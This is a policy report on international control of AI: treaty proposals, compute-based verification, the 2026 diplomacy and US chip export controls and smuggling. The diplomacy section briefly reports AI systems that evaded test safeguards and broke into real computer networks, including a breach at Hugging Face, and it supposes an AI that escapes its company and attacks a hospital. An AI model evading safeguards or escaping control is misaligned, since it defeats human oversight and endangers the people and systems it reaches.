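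There are also few cases. The most favourable group has only two, missiles and early satellites, both from the US-Soviet rivalry. One of the five in the dead zone is motor vehicles, and it's hard to imagine many governments ever badly wanting a treaty on those. The study gives good reasons to expect that some technologies will be hard to control, but it can't give reliable odds.

A technology's place on the grid can also change, sometimes in ways that make it harder to control. In 1967 governments signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for inspections. Satellites still had few uses, and American officials were confident that they could recognise an orbiting bomb. A few years later satellites had become more versatile and much harder to tell apart. The treaty is still in force, but states have not agreed on any further limits on building weapons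 in space.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI by treaty to face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from the outside, and any evidence of their purpose will be deep in the software. But states will use similar software throughout their armed forces and economies, so revealing how one system works could expose many others. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to remain even after governments better understand what AI can do.

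This is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies. The study covers weapons and the platforms that carry them, and it excludes technologies that only make other things work better. The authors grade a sample of these excluded technologies in their appendix, including electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers. Most would fall in the dead zone, and none has been the subject of an international agreement. But the authors point out that rivals had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the lack of treaties might not be evidence about whether limits could be verified. If governments came to fear advanced AI as they fear nuclear war, they would have much more to gain from a limit, but we can't infer from the history of electricity whether they would find a way to verify it.

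*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the two concepts in more detail to foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who was working at OpenAI, agrees that these models are highly integrated and that their civilian and military uses are mostly hard to tell apart. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help with triage on a battlefield, and one that plans deliveries for a company could plan them for an army. The more general the model, the easier it is to move from one job to the other.

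Hickey adds that distinguishability varies over the life of a model. He looks separately at its inputs, its capabilities, the applications people build on it, and how companies and governments deploy it. Outsiders can learn something from deployment, such as whether a company works with a defence ministry and which uses it forbids. But a company can change its policy much faster than a shipyard can turn a freighter into a warship, so these signs are reassuring only while the policy lasts. AI may also help analysts find military activity in large amounts of data, or hinder them by filling the record with false information. Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

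Hickey considers computing power the most promising input for telling civilian and military work apart, although the same chips can model the climate or support military planning. Large training clusters, the collections of chips on which companies train their biggest models, therefore deserve a separate place on the grid from AI software. Software is about as deep in the dead zone as a technology can be, because people can copy it at almost no cost, hide it on ordinary computers and quickly adapt it to a new purpose. A large cluster is expensive and uses a lot of electricity, so it is much easier to find, even if its purpose remains hidden.

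Inspectors might not need to establish that purpose. If governments limited all training above a certain size, whether military or civilian, inspectors would only have to find out how much computing a developer had used. Nuclear inspectors can similarly account for enriched uranium without knowing what its owners intend to do with it. This would lower *d* but do much less to lower *s*, because a cluster may hold a company's most valuable models and may also do work for the armed forces. Large clusters therefore seem closer to nuclear plants than AI software does, but with far more secrets unrelated to the treaty. This advantage over software would disappear if developers learned to train dangerous models on small numbers of chips.

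Hickey takes the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as his model for reducing the danger. He proposes that states set red lines for military competition, share more information, use AI to make their activities more transparent, and restrict particular weapon platforms. Restricting platforms fits the historical record best, because the rule would apply to objects that inspectors can recognise and count, such as missiles or aircraft, rather than to software. But such restrictions would not cover civilian models, including any that were dangerous without a weapon.

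Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should focus more on how others use them than on whether others possess them. A government can't inspect every computer for malicious code, for instance, but it may be able to establish who shut down a hospital. This approach amounts to a limit on harm and avoids much of the inspection problem. They accept its main drawback, that states can respond only after the damage is done.

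## A treaty on AI: the proposals, the inspection problem and the diplomacy so far

By early December 2026 no governments had agreed to a binding international limit on how powerful an AI model anyone may train. The proposals range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to a channel through which two governments can warn each other of accidents. The more ambitious proposals depend on counting and monitoring the specialised chips that companies use to train AI.

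### From a worldwide ban to a warning line

In the *Summary* of its proposed treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, says that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it. The full plan appeared in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and forbids research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could still use today's AI.

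Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, explained how an earlier draft with 16 articles would work. It would ban training runs that use a large amount of computing, and a new international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would monitor medium-sized ones. Governments would move AI chips into buildings that this body could watch. The threshold is about eight H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Eight of them cost $200,000 to $300,000, so the rule would affect companies and universities but hardly anyone with a gaming computer. A member that suspected a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though no government has ever requested one under that convention. Penalties would range from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure.

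Scher wants to stop early because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a superintelligence, a situation he compares to driving towards a cliff in fog. His draft bans training but lets people run existing models, on the assumption that none of them is dangerous yet. He admits that this line between training and running models would have to move if someone had already trained a dangerous one. The assumption looked safer in 2025 than a year later, when heads of government were citing AI systems that had broken into real computer networks.

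The published plan acknowledges several drawbacks. Members would give up useful inventions, the United States would surrender its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a body with this much power could help authoritarian governments. The plan also doesn't settle when or how the ban would end, which some critics object to.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, made a shorter case for prohibition in Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home first and then negotiate an international agreement. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any country that tried to develop it. He notes that people also thought nuclear non-proliferation impossible, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The nuclear precedent is weak support for a ban, because nine states built the weapon anyway, and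 fear of retaliation probably did as much as any treaty to keep them from using it.

Other designs would limit harm while letting companies keep building more powerful models under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would require strict oversight of any project above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security against theft and how the company makes decisions. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. This is the closest of the proposals to an "IAEA for AI", although its inspectors would have to judge whether a model is safe, whereas nuclear inspectors only have to establish whether any material is missing.

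Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also favour verifiable restraint, arguing that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that the companies can report and independent auditors can check. Because these constraints apply to the process, inspectors would not need to work out whether a finished model is civilian or military, the question that led Vaynman and Volpe to expect arms control for AI to fail.

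A coalition could also act without the two leading powers. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with members of the European Union, admit AI products to their combined market only if the makers accept testing before release and independent audits. This applies the logic of the ozone treaty's trade rules to companies instead of to countries outside the treaty. It might work on a firm that earns much of its income abroad, but it would not affect a model that a company or an army used only in its own country.

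The United States and China have begun to set up the least demanding design, a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other.

| Design | Goal | Who must agree | How others would see a breach | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (MIRI, Miotti) | Ban | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Chip counts, inspections, spies, whistleblowers | Sanctions, or even destruction of data centres |
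| Conditional treaty | Limit on harm | States with advanced AI companies | Audits of projects above a compute threshold | An order to pause |
| Market coalition (LaForge and Orr) | Limit on harm | Large importers of AI | Tests and audits before release | Loss of the market |
| US-Chinese warning channel | Limit on harm | Two governments | No agreed method | Nothing specified |

### How inspectors would follow a training run

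The first two designs in the table rest on a simple relationship:

training compute = number of chips × calculations per second × share of that speed achieved × length of the run

An H100 chip performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second at best, and might manage 40 per cent of that in a real training run. If a treaty banned training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a cluster of 50,000 H100s could reach the limit in about six days, while eight of them would need 99 years. Inspectors who know how many chips a country has, and where they are, can therefore tell a lot about what it could train without examining the chips themselves.

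The count would begin with existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and companies usually announce them. Scher notes that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a cluster of 50,000 uses as much as a town. Miotti points out that analysts at the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite pictures to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Power records would also help inspectors check declared chip counts. If a site declared 10,000 chips but used enough electricity for 30,000, its operator would have to explain the difference.

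Small data centres are much harder to find. Each government would have to order chip owners to report what they held, and other governments would have to trust that it had enforced the order. Scher hopes that most companies will obey the law and that some employees will report those that don't. That hope is reasonable if a company is hiding chips from its government, but much less so if the government is helping to hide them.

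New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the essential machines. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the main processor parts, though he calls the figure speculative. Inspectors at the gates could record everything that left, much as nuclear inspectors record shipments of plutonium. But a treaty would need the consent of every country with such a factory, including China if its chipmakers caught up.

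An inventory shows what a country could do, and inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. One method starts with a declaration. A developer reports a training run and how many chips it will use, then saves copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, repeat the calculations on other chips and see whether they arrive at nearly the same result. They don't have to repeat the whole run. If a developer falsified a share *f* of the intervals and inspectors checked *n* of them, then

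chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a developer falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, inspectors who checked 60 would detect the fraud about 95 per cent of the time. But this tests only the work the developer declared. Chips that were supposed to be idle could be training something else, so inspectors would also need a trustworthy record of how each chip was used.

The chips could make that record themselves. Scher calls this "the gold standard" but says that present chips are not secure enough. A country that owns a chip can open, probe and tamper with it for as long as it likes, using all the resources of its intelligence services. Baker and colleagues, whose verification study covers projects with thousands of chips, also consider separate devices that inspectors would attach to the chips. A suspicious government might trust such a device more if both sides had helped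 design it.

Another approach would make forbidden work impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. When many groups train one model together, they have to combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), that could mean sending two terabytes each time. This would take almost four and a half hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, and a long run can have 100,000 steps. Chips that only answer users' questions exchange very little data with other groups, so the limit would hardly affect them.

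This method has two weaknesses. Engineers are learning to train models over slow connections, which Scher lists as an open problem. Developers also increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use. A rule that separates training from use may therefore become harder to apply, even if inspectors can still find every chip.

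Analysts can already locate large data centres, and chip factories already keep records of what they ship. Governments could probably compile a reasonably good inventory of the biggest sites within months of agreeing to try. Scher describes the methods for checking what chips compute as early-stage research and sets no date for them. Devices attached to existing chips, and the software for repeating parts of a run, might take a few years, most of it spent on having experts try to defeat them. Chips with reliable built-in records would take longest, because companies need several years to design a chip and produce it in quantity, and owners would keep using their old ones. These times are rough guesses based on how long chip development normally takes. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would begin with little more than inventories, electricity bills, visits and informers.

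The MIRI plan also forbids research, because better methods let developers train a stronger model with the same chips. Scher points out that governments already ban some kinds of research, but he calls verification of this ban one of the plan's weak points. A few researchers with a new idea use no more electricity than any other office, so their power use wouldn't reveal them. If they succeeded, each threshold in the treaty would permit a more dangerous model than its drafters had intended, and governments would have to lower the limits repeatedly. MIRI claims only that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and says that progress in AI could make it less effective.

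### Spies, inspectors and sceptics

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, discusses the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. He argues that monitoring, espionage and political doubt reinforce one another, and this could happen with AI too. Inspectors in a data centre would be close to some of the most valuable software in the world, so the host would suspect them of spying and restrict what they saw. That would leave questions open, and opponents of the treaty in the inspecting country would use those questions to demand more intrusive inspections, which would make the host more suspicious still.

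The doubts would also be hard to settle with evidence, because no inspection can prove that a secret data centre does not exist. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side is cheating, and that an inspection would expose a cheat 70 per cent of the time. If inspectors find nothing, the official should lower the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7 per cent

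A senator who began at 60 per cent would still be at 31 per cent after the same inspection. Both have reasoned correctly, and the senator can honestly vote against the treaty. Because ratification in the United States requires two-thirds of the Senate, a minority of sceptics could block it.

The best reply from advocates of a treaty is that monitoring only needs to reveal a dangerous violation in time for others to respond. If a forbidden training run takes tens of thousands of chips, a treaty can still work when inspectors can't account for a few hundred. This reply is strong today, but it gets weaker as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

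Inspectors can also learn less than people fear. In chemical plants, for example, companies may cover unrelated equipment during an inspection. Similarly, inspectors could repeat part of a training run on a sealed computer inside the host country, so that only the verdict left the building. Engineers would still have to convince two hostile intelligence services that no other information could leak.

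A more uncomfortable reply is that the secrets may already have been stolen. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing trained models from American companies. If it is, inspections would give away less than US officials assume. But a public that learned of such thefts would be unlikely to trust China to keep a treaty, which would make another part of Daley's problem worse.

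Finally, governments could start where doubts about compliance matter least, as they did with the partial test ban of 1963. For AI, that might mean limiting only the largest training runs. Such a limit would be worth having, and a few years of inspections that found no violations might persuade some sceptics. But whatever a partial treaty leaves out may continue for a long time, as underground testing, which the 1963 treaty allowed, did for nearly three decades.

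### The diplomacy of 2026

In February 2026, at a summit in Delhi, 88 countries endorsed a declaration on AI with only voluntary commitments. A text that so many governments can accept probably requires little of any of them. President Trump visited Beijing in May, and researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the visit had helped move AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks between the United States and China.

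The United States meanwhile opposed new international bodies. It held the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and hosted its technology ministers in North Carolina at the start of September. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said beforehand that Washington would ask members not to create any new institutions for overseeing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. The ministers adopted a consensus statement that covers AI along with research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026).

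Three weeks later a group of mostly smaller powers asked for the kind of institution that Washington had opposed. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a statement (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It initially had 22 supporters from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They cited AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and entered real computer systems. The best-known case was a July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

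The leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

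The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by late October, but it is not binding. It neither creates an agency nor defines the levels of capability that would bring states together, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call matters mainly because it shows that a sizeable group of governments will publicly ask for verification, though that group does not include the countries with the most advanced AI companies.

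The two leading powers took a separate path. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the White House in late September, American officials announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

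War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls these arrangements confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. They include no verification or enforcement and do not slow either country's AI development, so they are not arms control. They could still be useful. For example, if an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt warning might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war.

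France then tried to bring in the companies. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose first commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the signatories include six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The companies that signed promised outside testing and ways to shut their systems down. The text sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said it was too weak.

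It makes sense for companies to sign an agreement on AI, though company signatures are unusual in diplomacy. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. An AI company can decide by itself to release a model unless a law prevents it, which no company could have done with a nuclear weapon.

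Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The day after the meeting, however, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and several other outlets carried his account.

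The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to China's state news agency, Xi told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is a general aim rather than a rule for armies. In 2024 the two governments stated publicly that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that to other major operations, but "major" is undefined, and neither side has described any way to check compliance.

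American officials also limited what the understanding might lead to. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes the treasury secretary saying of the AI race that "we must stay ahead". Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". His statements are compatible with a hotline and perhaps with shared testing methods, but they seem hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in American data centres.

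The next diplomatic occasion is the G20 leaders' summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where the American hosts expect 34 countries. Trump and Xi may hold their fourth meeting of 2026 there. Portfolio's *Nem hívja meg Amerika az IMF és a Világbank vezetőit* (2026) reported on 3 December that the United States would not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, a further sign of how Washington regards international institutions. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes an agenda that treats AI mainly as a source of innovation and growth, so another member would have to propose oversight. Governments that want oversight are more likely to look to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

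### Why the leader might refuse

The strongest case for a treaty is that a country that races to build a superintelligence and cannot control it loses along with everyone else. Scher lists this among several differences between AI and nuclear weapons, since a country that builds a bomb gains an advantage over its enemies. A treaty is also better made early, because two governments and a handful of companies now lead the field, a few factories make the chips, and each of these numbers will probably rise.

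Opponents can reply that a treaty would impose large and certain losses to prevent a danger that experts still dispute. The ozone treaty restricted a product with a market of around $10 billion, by Scher's estimate, whereas investors valued Nvidia alone at $4 trillion when he spoke. Sales and share prices measure different things, but the gap is still enormous. Punishing violations would also be difficult. Russia suffered little for breaking the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and an attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the catastrophe the treaty was supposed to prevent.

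The leading country has another reason to refuse, because a treaty would freeze or erase its lead. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) still argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether this is true depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks the race is, as an example with invented numbers shows.

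Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each country 90. A treaty that both sides keep is worth 0. The leader has a three-in-four chance of winning, and *p* is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. For the leader, an open race is worth

(1 − *p*) × (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10) − 90*p* = 5 − 95*p*

For the follower it is worth −5 − 85*p*. A country that cheated undetected while the other kept the treaty would certainly win the race, so cheating is worth 10 − 100*p*.

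| Chance of catastrophe | Leader, open race | Follower, open race | Either country, undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +3.1 | −6.7 | +8.0 |
| 7% | −1.7 | −11.0 | +3.0 |
| 15% | −9.3 | −17.8 | −5.0 |

At a risk of 2 per cent, the leader prefers to race, and the follower's wish for a treaty makes no difference. At 7 per cent, both want a treaty but would cheat if they could get away with it, so the treaty depends on inspections. At 15 per cent, neither wants to cheat, but each would still race if it expected the other to, because it would then face the danger anyway. Inspections would serve mainly to reassure each side that the other was complying. Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds at 15 per cent and, if inspections work, at 7 per cent. It fails at 2 per cent, and Trump, who in Shenzhen called the technology "almost completely good", seems to put the risk near that level.

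On these numbers, a smaller lead could also change the leader's mind. If the leader's chance of winning fell to one half, an open race would be worth −90*p*, which is worse than a treaty at any level of risk. A frightening accident could also change the leader's mind by raising its estimate of *p*. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains why one country cannot usefully slow down alone and describes a slowdown that begins only after such a "warning shot". The July breach at Hugging Face was a mild one. Within three months it had contributed to the September call and perhaps to the incident channel, but it had not led to any limits. A worse accident might, but it would be reckless to count on one that is bad enough to persuade governments and still mild enough to recover from.

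American politics could shift sooner than that. By Wiblin's count, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, and some Republican senators also want stricter rules for AI. But Congress cannot negotiate a treaty, and it would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto of an ordinary bill. Wiblin therefore looks for measures that already have wide support. He thinks both parties would vote to restore and strengthen controls on selling AI chips to China, and that these would give the United States a better bargaining position if it ever wanted a treaty. The controls would also give China another reason to build its own chip factories, and no treaty inspectors have yet been invited into those.

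## Export controls: encryption in the 1990s, AI chips today

Governments that can't agree on a treaty can still act alone by controlling what their own companies sell abroad. The United States has done this twice to limit the spread of computing technology, but it could not always make others comply. In the 1990s it tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners and eventually gave up. Since 2022 it has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China, with more success, though many still get through.

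### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about a trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and no computer could try every 128-bit key. For most of the Cold War the main users of encryption were armies and diplomats, so the United States put it on the same export list as tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption at home, but by the early 1990s a company that wanted to export ordinary software without a long fight over a licence generally had to limit its keys to 40 bits. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, could break 40-bit encryption.

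In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption. Other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Books were exempt from the export controls, so anyone could legally carry one abroad, scan it and turn it back into software. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

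The Clinton administration had meanwhile tried a compromise. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of the key, and would combine the halves when police had legal authority to listen in. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip, so investigators knew which key to request. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block. A user could generate random blocks until one passed the check, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make calls that the police could not decode. The chip sold badly anyway, and foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by the US government.

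Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the US constitution, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew its ruling to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling was less decisive than its reputation suggests.

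President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for governments to recover the keys. In January 2000, his administration let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a single technical review.

### Why the encryption controls failed

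Software can be copied almost for free, so the law had to prevent every leak to stop PGP from spreading. Customs officers had nothing to find when a copy crossed the border. The law set severe penalties, but these mainly deterred companies with lawyers and assets, which were not the ones giving encryption away.

The mathematics was also public, and good programmers lived in many countries. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. When a foreign product replaced an American one, an American company lost a sale, and spying on the buyer became no easier.

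By then business needed encryption too. People would not type their credit card numbers into a website if a thief could intercept them, and Netscape had to offer a 128-bit version of its browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Faster computers also made short keys easier to break. In 1995 a French student broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days with machines borrowed from his colleagues. Three years later a campaign group built a computer for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls.

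The controls did keep strong encryption from becoming standard for several years. For much of the decade, most foreigners used software with weak encryption or none, partly because companies did not want the trouble of making two versions. But the controls probably did very little to keep encryption from capable enemies, who could download PGP. The controls also created a security risk that nobody had planned for. Many websites went on accepting the weak export keys for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

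### What makes a chip easier to control

AI chips are physical objects, and the few companies that dominate their production, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, are all in countries friendly to the United States. American law also covers many chips made in foreign factories with American tools or software. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of their chipmaking machines. Foreign suppliers had undermined the encryption controls, but there was no equivalent source of advanced chips.

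The US issued its first export controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that they cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them. They also cover chipmaking equipment, to prevent China from making the restricted chips itself.

The rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

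TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives its total processing performance, about 15,800. The 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. The government dropped the connection test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed within the new limits.

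| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800, with slower connections | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Allowed, except from April to July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800, with more memory | Approved customers only, since December 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Restricted |

A precise numerical limit is easy to enforce, and it also tells the manufacturer exactly what it may build.

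American policy then became less consistent. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025) puts the H200 at roughly six times the power of the H20. Approving a much stronger chip in December is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the H20 was dangerous in April, and taking a quarter of the sales gives the government a financial reason to approve them.

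Few H200s reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing restricted imports. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Later in the year, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong. Chinese officials did not want the country to depend on American technology, so they let several large internet companies have about 10,000 each and held back the rest. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips. But prices suggest that Chinese companies still want the H200. By late October, an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server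 with eight of them, around three times the price a year earlier.

### A third of China's computing power

In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI chip smuggling before October 2023, when the United States tightened its limits. By early 2024 large operations were under way, and journalists soon interviewed members of eight networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers, when they learned that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines, so inspectors under an AI treaty would have to check more than serial numbers.

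The most careful public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the trade in two ways. It first added up cases from indictments and press investigations in which chips had left the legal supply chain, for a total of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for doubtful allegations and undiscovered cases, it arrived at a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave a median of 700,000. It is reassuring that the two results roughly agree, though both methods rely partly on the same news reports.

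Two unproven cases make up about nine-tenths of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company, although they state explicitly that only $510 million of it reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Megaspeed says it has obeyed American law, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. The adjustment for undiscovered cases affects the estimate even more. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it treats anything from 10 to 80 per cent as plausible.

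Other evidence points to a large trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, identified at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within about seven months. The last number is tiny, but it comes from Chinese government records, so the buyers evidently felt little need to hide.

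### Renting what you may not buy

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting time on them in other countries, which was generally legal. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, which owns TikTok, a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said that much of the new data-centre capacity in Malaysia was for Chinese firms.

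The US government moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts this to about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that already provide more than that have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also covers companies based in about 20 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion.

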